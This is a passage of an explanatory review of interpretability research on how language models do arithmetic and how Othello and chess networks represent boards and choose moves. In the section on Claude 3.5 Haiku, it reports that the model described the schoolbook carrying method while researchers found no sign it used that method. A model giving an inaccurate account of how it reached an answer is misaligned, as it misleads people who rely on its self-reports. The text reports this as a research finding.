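The same pattern appeared in Qwen3, which splits numbers mostly into single digits, and in Olmo 3, which splits them largely into groups of three. Reading digits separately is therefore not enough to make a model calculate exactly, at least in this task. Reasoning in writing seems to help more. Given 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm to compare, a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons in writing before it answers converted the first length to 45.97 mm and chose correctly. The researchers describe explicit conversion as common in its outputs, although on easy comparisons it sometimes just wrote that one length was far larger.

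They also located the parts of the models' activations that represent the number difference and the unit difference, and replaced each with its value from another comparison. When they did this in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, the answer matched the prediction about 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Replacing the parts that represent the two lengths on a common scale worked less well.

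But the researchers predicted the answer after each swap by adding the two differences exactly, which is the correct rule for comparing the quantities. The result therefore fits a model that does the right calculation imprecisely about as well as it fits a bag of heuristics. The main evidence for heuristics is how well the coarse cues predict the model's preferences in close comparisons. Sasaki and colleagues caution that their methods give a simplified account of the models' behaviour and do not uniquely identify the mechanism behind it.

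## Is there a general method beneath the arithmetic rules?

Most of the rules Nikankin and colleagues found respond to the result of a calculation, so they don't explain how the model computes that result. Researchers in several later studies looked for the missing step, mostly in the same Llama models or closely related ones. They already had a candidate, the general method a much smaller network was known to use for addition.

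### Adding on a clock

The small network did modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 is 7. Networks trained on such sums first memorise their examples and get new sums wrong. Much later, their accuracy on new sums rises sharply, which researchers call grokking. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) write in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that a researcher discovered this by accident, after leaving a network training during a holiday and coming back to find that it could do sums it had never seen.

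Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how. The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Going all the way round takes care of the restart at 113. The position of the sum follows from the positions of the two numbers by the usual formulas for adding angles:

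cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The network then has to turn a position back into a number. It scores each candidate answer c by how close c lies to a + b, and it does so on several circles at once:

score of c = cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + cos(w₂(a + b − c)) + …

Each term belongs to one circle, and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on it. One circle would be enough in theory, but Beckmann and Queloz point out that it would be imprecise. On a circle that goes round once in 113 steps, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. On a circle that goes round 40 times in those steps, the neighbours score −0.61, but a number 17 steps away scores 0.99. Only the right answer scores high on every circle. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues'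 networks used between three and eight circles.

The circuit for the general method grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and accuracy jumped suddenly when training removed those answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as noise that had hampered the general method.

So a transformer can learn a general algorithm, which counts against Mims's suggestion that something in the architecture rules it out. But this was an easy case, because there are only 12,769 sums of two numbers below 113 and the network trained on nothing else. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that only two families of circuits matter in such a network, one that memorises and one that generalises. A language model learns addition alongside everything else in its training text, and could end up with many partial methods. Even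 in small networks, changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same task.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the clock method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right and Pythia 77.2%, compared with the 23% and 30% that Nikankin and colleagues had measured. The additions used smaller numbers this time, and the prompts included instructions, which helped significantly. GPT-J and Pythia are therefore somewhat better at addition than the prompts without instructions suggested.

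The researchers found that the models' internal representation of a number a is close to a combination of nine values:

a, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first value is a position on a straight line. Each pair after it is a position on a circle that repeats every T numbers. For example, 47 is 7/10 of the way round the circle with period 10 and 47/100 of the way round the circle with period 100. A line and a circle together make a spiral, or helix, so the researchers call the whole structure a helix.

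In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, they propose that addition works as follows:

1. The model represents a and b as helices, each at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b.
4. Neurons in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the score of the matching answer.

To test the first step, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the representation of *a* from one sum into another and measured how much the score of the first sum's answer rose. With the real activations, it rose by up to 8.34. When they inserted only the nine-value approximation, it still rose by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial in *a*. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the helix when it adds. The helix did less well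 on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably doesn't fully describe how models represent numbers.

They also showed that the helix for a + b describes the last token's activations well, and that the model switches between the two kinds of neuron at around layer 19. They could not determine how the neurons in step 3 turn two helices into one. They suspect the neurons use the angle formulas above, but could not isolate that computation in the model.

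This is a big gap, because step 3 is where the addition happens. A model could also use many narrow rules to get from two helices to the correct third one, and the tests of the steps before and after it would give the same results. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the clock method may be one of several that the models use together. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the three models at addition.

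### Changing one digit of the answer

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues report a structure closer to column addition, in which models have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds of the answer. ("Modular" here means that the parts work separately, and doesn't refer to arithmetic with remainders.) Llama3-8B receives 347 as a single token, so its input doesn't force it to work digit by digit.

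The researchers identified units-digit neurons by looking for ones whose activation depends mainly on the units digits of the two numbers. Such a neuron should respond similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, which all add 7 and 1 in the units place. They then replaced these neurons' activations with those from another sum. In their example, the model is computing 347 + 231 = 578 and receives the units activations from 261 + 512 = 773. Its answer becomes 573, with only the last digit changed.

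That is the ideal outcome, and it often did not happen. The table shows how often the model's answer flipped to exactly the intended one, for the pairs of sums in which the second number differed:

| Model | Add: units | Add: tens | Add: hundreds | Subtract: units | Subtract: tens | Subtract: hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |
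| Llama3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |

The researchers also tried several cut-offs for deciding which neurons belong to a group, and these figures come from the one that worked best. In Llama3-8B, an average of 60% of the neurons in each layer belonged to one of the digit groups for addition, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5% of each layer's neurons to reproduce the model's answers.

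Still, when the intervention did change something, it usually changed the right digit. In the worst case, the tens digit of subtractions in Llama3-70B, the original answer lost about 15 percentage points of probability, and 11 of them went to the intended answer. Random interference would have spread those points across many answers. The low flip rates suggest that much of the information about each digit also reaches the answer by other routes.

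Carrying is the harder problem. Baeumel and colleagues built their main tests from sums in which no column exceeds 9, so each digit of the answer depends on one column and a table of one-digit sums would be enough. In a separate test on Llama3-8B, they took 347 + 231 again and inserted the units activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. If the units group also handled the carry, the answer should become 582. The intervention mostly favoured 572, which has the right last digit but lacks the carry.

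The carry must therefore come from somewhere else, possibly from attention heads, since the study examined only neurons. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which follows addition through the layers of Llama-3-8B, cites earlier work that found attention heads that route carries in other models. But unless carrying is also explained, the separate digit groups are only part of a general method for addition.

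### Six months after August

The best evidence for a general method comes from questions that don't look like arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. Earlier work had found that models represent the months as a circle of 12, which suggested that the model might add months by moving round that circle, as the small network did with its circle of 113.

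To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February. The researchers showed this by patching between different kinds of question. For each task separately, they first located the small part of the residual stream that holds the result at layer 18. When they took that part from "6 + 8 =" and inserted it into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Inserting the result from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition made the model answer 14. The same month could also have more than one value at this stage, so March could appear as 3 or as 15, depending on the question.

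This is better evidence than a pattern fitted to one task, because the researchers never fitted anything to make the tasks interchangeable. But patching from months into additions gave the predicted number in just over 60% of cases, even counting 114 as a success when the prediction was 14. For weekdays, the numbers came out four too high, as if Monday were 5, and the researchers had to allow for that in later tests.

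Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, perform most of its addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The model uses smaller subsets of the same 28 for the questions about months and weekdays.

These neurons fall into groups, and each group works out where the sum lies on a circle with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 8 + 6, the circles narrow down the answer like this:

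| Period | Numbers below 200 at the same position as 14 | Angle between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | All even numbers | 180° |
| 5 | 4, 9, 14, 19, … | 72° |
| 10 | 4, 14, 24, 34, … | 36° |
| 20 | 14, 34, 54, 74, … | 18° |
| 50 | 14, 64, 114, 164 | 7.2° |
| 100 | 14, 114 | 3.6° |

The circle with period 100 would be enough alone if the model could read it exactly. But 13 and 15 are only 3.6° away from 14 on that circle, and the circles with shorter periods separate them more widely. When the researchers switched off the two neurons with period 2, which track whether the sum is odd or even, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

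When the researchers moved the sum from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model became more likely to answer 114 as well as 14, and 114 was occasionally the more likely of the two. This is because 100 is a multiple of every period in the table, so 14 and 114 are at the same position on all six circles. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never represents the hundreds in questions about months because the sums are always small.

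The neurons may also help explain the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not. In Llama models, each neuron computes two values from the residual stream and multiplies them. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one value from each of the numbers being added, which gives the kind of product the angle formulas require. In ordinary additions, though, all 28 respond to a mixture of both numbers, so this doesn't yet show how the model computes 47 + 35.

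### Where the months go wrong

If the model moved round a circle of 12, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January. In fact it is much harder:

| Task | Correct when the answer stays within the cycle | Correct when it wraps round |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% |

When the model gets a question about months wrong, it has often done the addition correctly. For example, it gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but October is month 10, and patching the model's internal result into an addition problem can make it output the correct total, 30. The model had computed the sum but failed to convert 30 into June. Across the month questions the model got wrong, patching produced the correct total in 63% of interventions. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works.

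A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a general method, because the method may have worked and a later step failed. Queloz and Beckmann go further and call the shared mechanism "a truly general and reliable algorithm". The mechanism is general in the sense that it serves four kinds of question. But the researchers tested it in only one model, and only on addition with numbers up to 100, so we don't know whether it handles questions such as "four months before July". Leaving only the 28 neurons on affected sums of two large numbers the most, which suggests that other neurons help with those sums.

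### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, uses the same mixture of precise and approximate information. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the answer is about 92, and another works out that its last digit is 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model answers 95.

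The two paths are real, and the researchers could disturb one while leaving the other mostly intact. When they suppressed the model's representation of the 6 in 36 + 59, it answered 98, as it would if it kept the tens and added 9 to 9. But this simple account doesn't predict every result. Suppressing the 9 in 59 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92.

The last-digit path depends on a rule that is narrow in what it computes but applies in a wide range of situations. The rule is that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Anthropic's researchers found the component for this rule active in a table of costs, in astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960. The year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the component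 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the researchers found no sign that it had used this method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them. So asking a model how it calculates is not a good way to find out. But the researchers' own method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts.

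### Are the rules and the circles the same thing?

Some of the arithmetic rules are parts of a more general method. For example, a neuron could follow the circle with period 10 and peak when the result ends in 4. Its activation would be 1 for those results, 0.81 for results ending in 3 or 5, 0.31 for 2 or 6, and negative for the rest. Because it would be most active on calculations whose results end in 4, Nikankin and colleagues' test would label it a modulo rule. Someone looking for Fourier features would call the same neuron part of a circle.

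A neuron that seems to follow a narrow rule can also be part of a more general method. One of Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. Together with the other neurons in its group, it gives the position of the sum on the circle with period 5. In their small set of examples, Baeumel and colleagues likewise found a rule for even results among the neurons for the units digit, and a rule for results from 900 to 999 among those for the hundreds digit.

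An orderly method can also look disordered when researchers analyze it with the wrong mathematical tool. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that learn modular multiplication convert each number into an exponent and add the exponents, much as people once multiplied with tables of logarithms. Researchers had considered this method less interpretable than the one for addition because the networks seemed to use every available frequency, but they seemed to do so only because the analysis used a tool suited to addition.

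But some rules are harder to describe with circles. Nikankin and colleagues' neuron for products divisible by 13 doesn't fit any of the six periods. Their neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't fit the circle with period 100, because a neuron that followed that circle would also be active around 65 and 265. Anthropic's researchers found components for sums that begin with particular digits, which circles don't describe well either.

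The studies also disagree about what happens in the middle of a calculation. For 47 + 35, they suggest the following:

| Study | How the model gets to 82 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Many rules raise the scores of several numbers, and 82 gets the most | How neurons detect properties of the result |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | It combines the helices for 47 and 35 into the helix for 82 | How it combines them |
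| *Modular Arithmetic* | One group of neurons gives a 2 and another gives a 7, which has to become an 8 | Where the carry comes from |
| Feucht and colleagues | A few neurons find the position of 82 on several circles | How it handles larger numbers |

The accounts make different predictions about carrying. A model that adds digits separately has to carry, but one that uses a circle with period 100 doesn't, because turning by 47 and then by 35 ends at 82. The experiment that produced 572 rather than 582 favours the separate-digit account, at least for sums of three-digit numbers. If the model had only combined "near 578" with "ends in 2", as Claude seems to do, it should have been more likely to output 582, which is closer to 578. But the experiment replaced a large share of the model's neurons and didn't measure the effect on the circles.

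The other disagreement is over whether the model ever works out the sum or only collects hints about which answer is likely. The evidence from months is hard to explain with hints alone. Even when a model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, the number 30, the sum of 20 and 10, is present at layer 18 and still works when researchers move it into another problem. Hints about which month is likely would not favour the token 30. Llama models most likely compute a total using a small set of cooperating neurons, and many of the rules in later layers help turn that total into an answer. It remains an open question whether such neurons amount to an algorithm, but they supply much of what the original list of rules left out.

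## How does a network trained on Othello moves keep track of the board?

A short program can work out the exact Othello position after any sequence of moves, so researchers can compare what a network represents with the true board, square by square. The middle steps of a language model's arithmetic are harder to study because nobody knows in advance what the model should be representing there.

### A network that sees only moves

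Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs along a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't trap any discs misses a turn, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. An occupied square never becomes empty again, but its disc can change colour many times, and one move can flip discs in several directions.

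In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million weights to predict the next move in Othello. The training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves. The model's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and its only input is the list of squares played so far. It was given no information that there was a board, that C4 lies next to B4, or that discs change colour. Because the moves were random, it could learn which moves are legal but not which are good.

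On new games, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any game that opens on C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on sequences it had never seen was still only 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

Beckmann and Queloz illustrate a possible explanation for this with a thought experiment about a crow outside a window. The crow hears two people call out their Othello moves but can't see the board. After many games it starts calling out moves too, and they are nearly always legal. Then you find that it has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the current position. Researchers needed two attempts to find the equivalent of this grid inside Othello-GPT.

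### Finding the board

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. These probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Slightly more complex, nonlinear probes had an error rate of only 1.7% at the best layer.

To check that the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting legal moves it left out and illegal moves it included. It made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for its predictions from before the edit. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce. The network can't have seen those positions in training, so this is strong evidence that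 it uses the board information to choose moves.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network, which predicts moves for both players, represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. A black disc is therefore "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect a disc's colour, which no single direction in the activations represents. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. Adding one of these directions to the activations flipped a disc in the network's representation of the board, leaving an average of only 0.10 errors in the predicted moves.

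A probe's high accuracy can still be misleading, because much of the board is easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) calculates how well one can predict each disc's colour from who placed it, ignoring flips. This baseline gets 80% of squares right, more than the linear probe for black and white (74%). The probe for "mine" and "yours" closes 92% of the gap between a similar baseline and a perfect score. The network therefore represents the effects of flips, which are the hard part of tracking the board.

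The network also seems to have only one such representation. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, removed the directions that their probes had used and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes were right 33% of the time, no better than chance.

### The rule for A4, B4 and C4

This doesn't explain how the network works out the board from a list of moves. A person would update the board after each move, but the network has only eight layers, too few to replay up to 60 moves one by one.

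Empty squares are easy to track because a square is occupied once its token has appeared in the list of moves. The note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces this to a few attention heads in the first layer that pass on which squares players have already used. Right after those heads, the probes that Nanda and colleagues trained could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

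Working out who owns an occupied square is much harder. The student researchers whose 2024 report Mitchell cited made this their main question, and their note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* follows one rule through the network in detail:

*If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".*

Suppose White has discs on B4 and C4, Black has one on D4, and Black plays A4. Black captures the discs on B4 and C4. It is now White's turn, and the discs on B4, C4 and D4 all belong to White's opponent, so the rule is right in this case.

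A single neuron in layer 1, the second of the network's eight layers, makes this update. A neuron in layer 0 that detects A4 helps activate it. Another neuron in layer 0 uses information that three attention heads bring from earlier moves, and blocks the layer 1 neuron when B4 is still empty.

The researchers checked the rule in 50 games. In six of them, B4 or C4 was empty when a player took A4, and the neuron stayed inactive. It fired in the other 44 and was right about B4 and C4 in 37. In the remaining seven, the move to A4 had captured discs in another direction, and B4 or C4 still belonged to the player about to move, so the neuron made the model's representation of the board less accurate. Later layers corrected the mistake every time, but in six of the seven games not until layer 3 or 4.

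The rule is also only one of several influences. In the example the researchers traced, the neuron contributed about 37% of a shift in how the network represented C4, and about 60% of the neuron's activation came from the A4 signal. The rule therefore accounts for about 22% of that shift (0.37 × 0.60).

This rule fully qualifies as a heuristic. The researchers conjectured that the network works out the whole board by adding up many rules like it. They also saw the network's estimate of who owns a square rise and fall from layer to layer before settling at around layer 5, as would be expected if the network were adding up conflicting rules. But this is weak evidence for a claim about the whole board, because a more orderly method that refined its answer in stages could produce the same pattern.

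### From the board to legal moves

The students had much broader evidence about the second half of the task, in which the network uses the board to find legal moves. A move is legal if a line of the opponent's discs runs from the empty square to one of the player's discs. For example, C1 is a legal move if D2 is "yours" and E3 is "mine". There are 1,036 of these patterns. A corner has 18, because the line can run in three directions and contain one to six of the opponent's discs.

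They found 610 neurons that detect such patterns almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99 across 60,000 positions. (An F1 score of 1 means a neuron is active exactly when one of its patterns is present.) 75.2% of the patterns had a detector this good, counting only neurons in layers 4 to 6 whose patterns all make the same move legal. Counting any neuron with an F1 score above 0.9 raised the share to 90.6%.

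Ablating these neurons changed the output, though not always in the expected direction. Switching off pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5% and barely changed the others. Switching them off in the final layer, layer 7, raised it by an average of 15%, so these neurons normally lower the probability of legal moves. The students suspected that this helps the network give every legal move the same probability, as training on random moves requires. If eight moves are legal, each should get 12.5%, even if one of them is legal for several reasons.

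Other rules are much rougher. The network gives illegal empty squares next to a disc higher scores than other illegal squares. Every legal move must be next to a disc, but that alone doesn't make a move legal. Some neurons, which the students called clock neurons, respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. This is useful because edges and corners are rarely legal early in the game.

The network chooses an illegal move 0.01% of the time, while a short ordinary program would never do so. The students suggested that these errors might come from rare positions that the network's learned rules handle badly, but they had not examined the errors.

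The researchers called their work an interim report, and its conclusion is more cautious than its title, which says that the network "learned a bag of heuristics". The bag of heuristics was their best guess, but they could not rule out that the network also contains a succinct algorithm. They also worried that the network was far too large for Othello, since one of the same size can learn chess. It had room for a huge number of separate rules, and a smaller network might have had to find a more compact method.

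"Heuristic" is also a slightly misleading word for the pattern neurons. Each detector is narrow, but unlike the rule of thumb for A4, the pattern it detects guarantees that the move is legal. A complete set of detectors for the 1,036 patterns would find every legal move.

### How much of the network follows rules?

The students planned to rebuild the network by hand from its rules, which would have been a far stronger test than finding examples. Singh and colleagues, who included two of the 2024 researchers, came closest. For each neuron they trained a decision tree, a flowchart of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs it had flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

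They then replaced those neurons, and similar ones in other layers, with the predictions of their flowcharts. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the same neurons or set them to their average activation. The flowcharts therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

A more targeted test gave a mixed result. For each square, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that would make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons for one pattern and compared positions that contained only that pattern with positions that contained only the other. The table shows the results for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board:

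| Effect on the legal move | Pattern whose neurons were off | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |

The neurons clearly matter most for the patterns that their flowcharts describe. But in about two-thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms they haven't found. Part of the explanation may be that the flowcharts are too short. Four questions can't fully describe a pattern with five discs in a line, so some of the neurons that didn't fit may follow rules that are too long to fit in a flowchart.

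Other findings suggest that the network does something more like updating the board from one position to the next. Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 post by Jim Maar, who identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not consist of rules in single neurons. This is some evidence that the A4 rule is not typical. Nanda and colleagues had already found that the network represents which discs the last move flipped. When they removed that signal for one disc, the predicted moves mostly changed to those that would be legal if the disc had not flipped.

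*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that, in the examples it examined, attention heads combined the board state left by earlier moves with the changes made by the latest move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose training does not reward computation at one move for helping to predict later moves. The myopic network represented the board much worse and predicted moves less accurately. This suggests that part of the board representation develops because it helps predict later moves, although the myopic network's training was also less stable.

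The network doesn't always need the full board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often had all the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough by then, because few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. But editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected. Measured against the edited board, the new predictions averaged 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 for the original ones, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler cues.

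### Is the board more than a list of separate facts?

A linear probe reads the board with 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. Many unrelated rules could plausibly have produced 192 unrelated directions. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) tested whether the directions have anything in common.

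Their probe has one vector for each square, whatever is on it, and one for each state ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), whatever the square. It converts the network's activations into a table of numbers, B, that links the two:

score for state *c* on square *s* = (vector for *s*) × B × (vector for *c*)

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 42% fewer adjustable numbers than the ordinary one. The ordinary probe, compressed to the same size by a standard method, reached only 85%. The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board. For a typical square, about 60% of the most similar vectors belonged to adjacent squares, far more than when the researchers used random codes instead of the network's activations. Edits based on these vectors changed the predicted moves correctly.

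The squares therefore share a structure in the network's representation of the board, which partly answers Mitchell's doubt that the representation is abstract. But Lee and colleagues say they are not claiming that the network computes the board this way, and they leave the link to its mechanisms for future work.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested whether the board representation depends on one set of rules. They trained networks on pairs of games, such as ordinary Othello and a version in which a move deletes trapped discs instead of flipping them. The directions that represent the board in ordinary Othello worked almost as well for editing the network's representation of the board in the other game as that game's own directions.

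In another pair, the games had the same rules, but the second used scrambled names for the squares. The network learned the same structure for both. The two sets of directions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but rotating one set raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions.

Some sequences of moves are legal both in ordinary Othello and in a variant that flips only the outermost trapped discs, but lead to different boards in the two games. Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit in the middle layers that determines which game's rules the network applies. Among moves legal in only one of the games, those legal in ordinary Othello had 48% of the probability before they intervened on the circuit. Pushing the circuit one way raised this to 68%, and pushing it the other way cut it to 1%.

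A lookup table for one game would not show this kind of sharing. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* reports that seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, learned the layout of the board when trained on Othello.

### When the network breaks the rules

The 0.01% error rate counts only the network's top choice. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves. The total stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by move 58. Nanda and colleagues had found that the network also represents the board less accurately near the end of the game, which may partly explain the rise.

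Cao and colleagues also trained linear probes that could tell legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: playing on an occupied square, trapping no opposing discs, and moving out of turn. A simpler detector, which measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next and needs no labelled examples, ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time, or 75% in its best version, compared with 50% by chance. The activations therefore carry information about whether a move is legal, but the researchers do not claim that the network uses it.

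Training makes a much bigger difference. Li and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on championship games:

| | Random games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Games used for training | 20 million | About 112,000 |
| Top choice illegal | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Lowest error of a nonlinear board probe | 1.7% | 9.4% |

Cao and colleagues cite another weakness that Vafa and his collaborators found in a network trained on championship games. It could predict a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Since both networks had the same design, the difference must come from training. The championship network was trained on about 180 times fewer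 games, and strong players avoid many legal moves.

### Are "world model" and "bag of heuristics" rivals here?

The "world model" and "bag of heuristics" descriptions mostly answer different questions. Othello-GPT represents the current board and uses that representation to choose moves, which is enough for a world model by the test from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, however the network computes the board. The neuron for A4 fits both descriptions because it uses a rule of thumb to change the network's representation of the board.

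The world-model and bag-of-heuristics explanations do conflict in the endgame, where shortcuts let the network find legal moves before it has finished working out the board. They also conflict if a world model has to include how the world changes, because a network that updates the board with separate rules for A4, B4 and every other square would have no single rule for flipping discs. It is still unsettled whether Othello-GPT works that way. Researchers have shown that hundreds of neurons follow narrow rules when the network turns the board into legal moves, but those rules are mostly exact. Approximate rules, which would justify calling the network a bag of heuristics, matter most when the network works out the board. The evidence about that step is limited to a few traced examples, and there are also signs of a more general update.

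## Do chess networks look ahead or only recognise patterns?

Othello-GPT only had to predict which moves were legal, whereas a chess network has to pick good ones. Two well-known ways to do this are looking ahead and recognising patterns. Looking ahead means trying a move, finding the opponent's best reply, and continuing until it is clear who comes out better. It is a general method because it works in any position, given enough time. An example of a pattern is a knight attacking the king and queen at once (a fork). This usually wins the queen, so a rule that detects it can favour the move without working out what happens next. People use both methods. Programmers have been writing look-ahead into chess engines for decades, so researchers know what to look for in a network that may have learned it from training.

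### Leela without its search

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program, which examines hundreds of continuations before each move. To find out what the network has learned, researchers switch off the search and study only the policy network, which gives each legal move a probability. The version in most of these studies is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights. It has one token for each of the 64 squares and produces its probabilities in a single forward pass, so it never receives the board that would result from a move. A move's score depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

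The network still plays well. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles with one pass through the network per move.

The policy network's training could have taught it either to look ahead or to recognise patterns. It was trained to predict how often the search would visit each move, so it had to estimate in one pass what the search had found in hundreds. Looking ahead would help with this, but so would knowing enough patterns. Monroe and colleagues found components that respond to such patterns in Maia-3, a related network that predicts human moves. Some respond to forks, for example, and are most active on the squares involved.

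### Three moves to checkmate

Jenner and colleagues' main example is a position in which White has a knight on f4 and a rook on d4, and Black's king is in the corner on h8. White can force checkmate:

1. The knight moves to g6 and gives check. This also clears the rook's path along its row.
2. Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with the pawn on h7, which opens the column in front of the king.
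3. The rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate.

The studies count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third. A rule that only counts pieces would reject the first move, because it gives away a knight.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, later traced how the network arrives at the knight move. They switched off every layer after a given point and converted what the network had computed so far into move probabilities:

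| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to g6 (correct) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 10.8% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 33.2% | 70.7% |
| Queen to g8, giving check | 40.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Rook to c4, attacking the queen | 0.3% | 69.4% | 14.9% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
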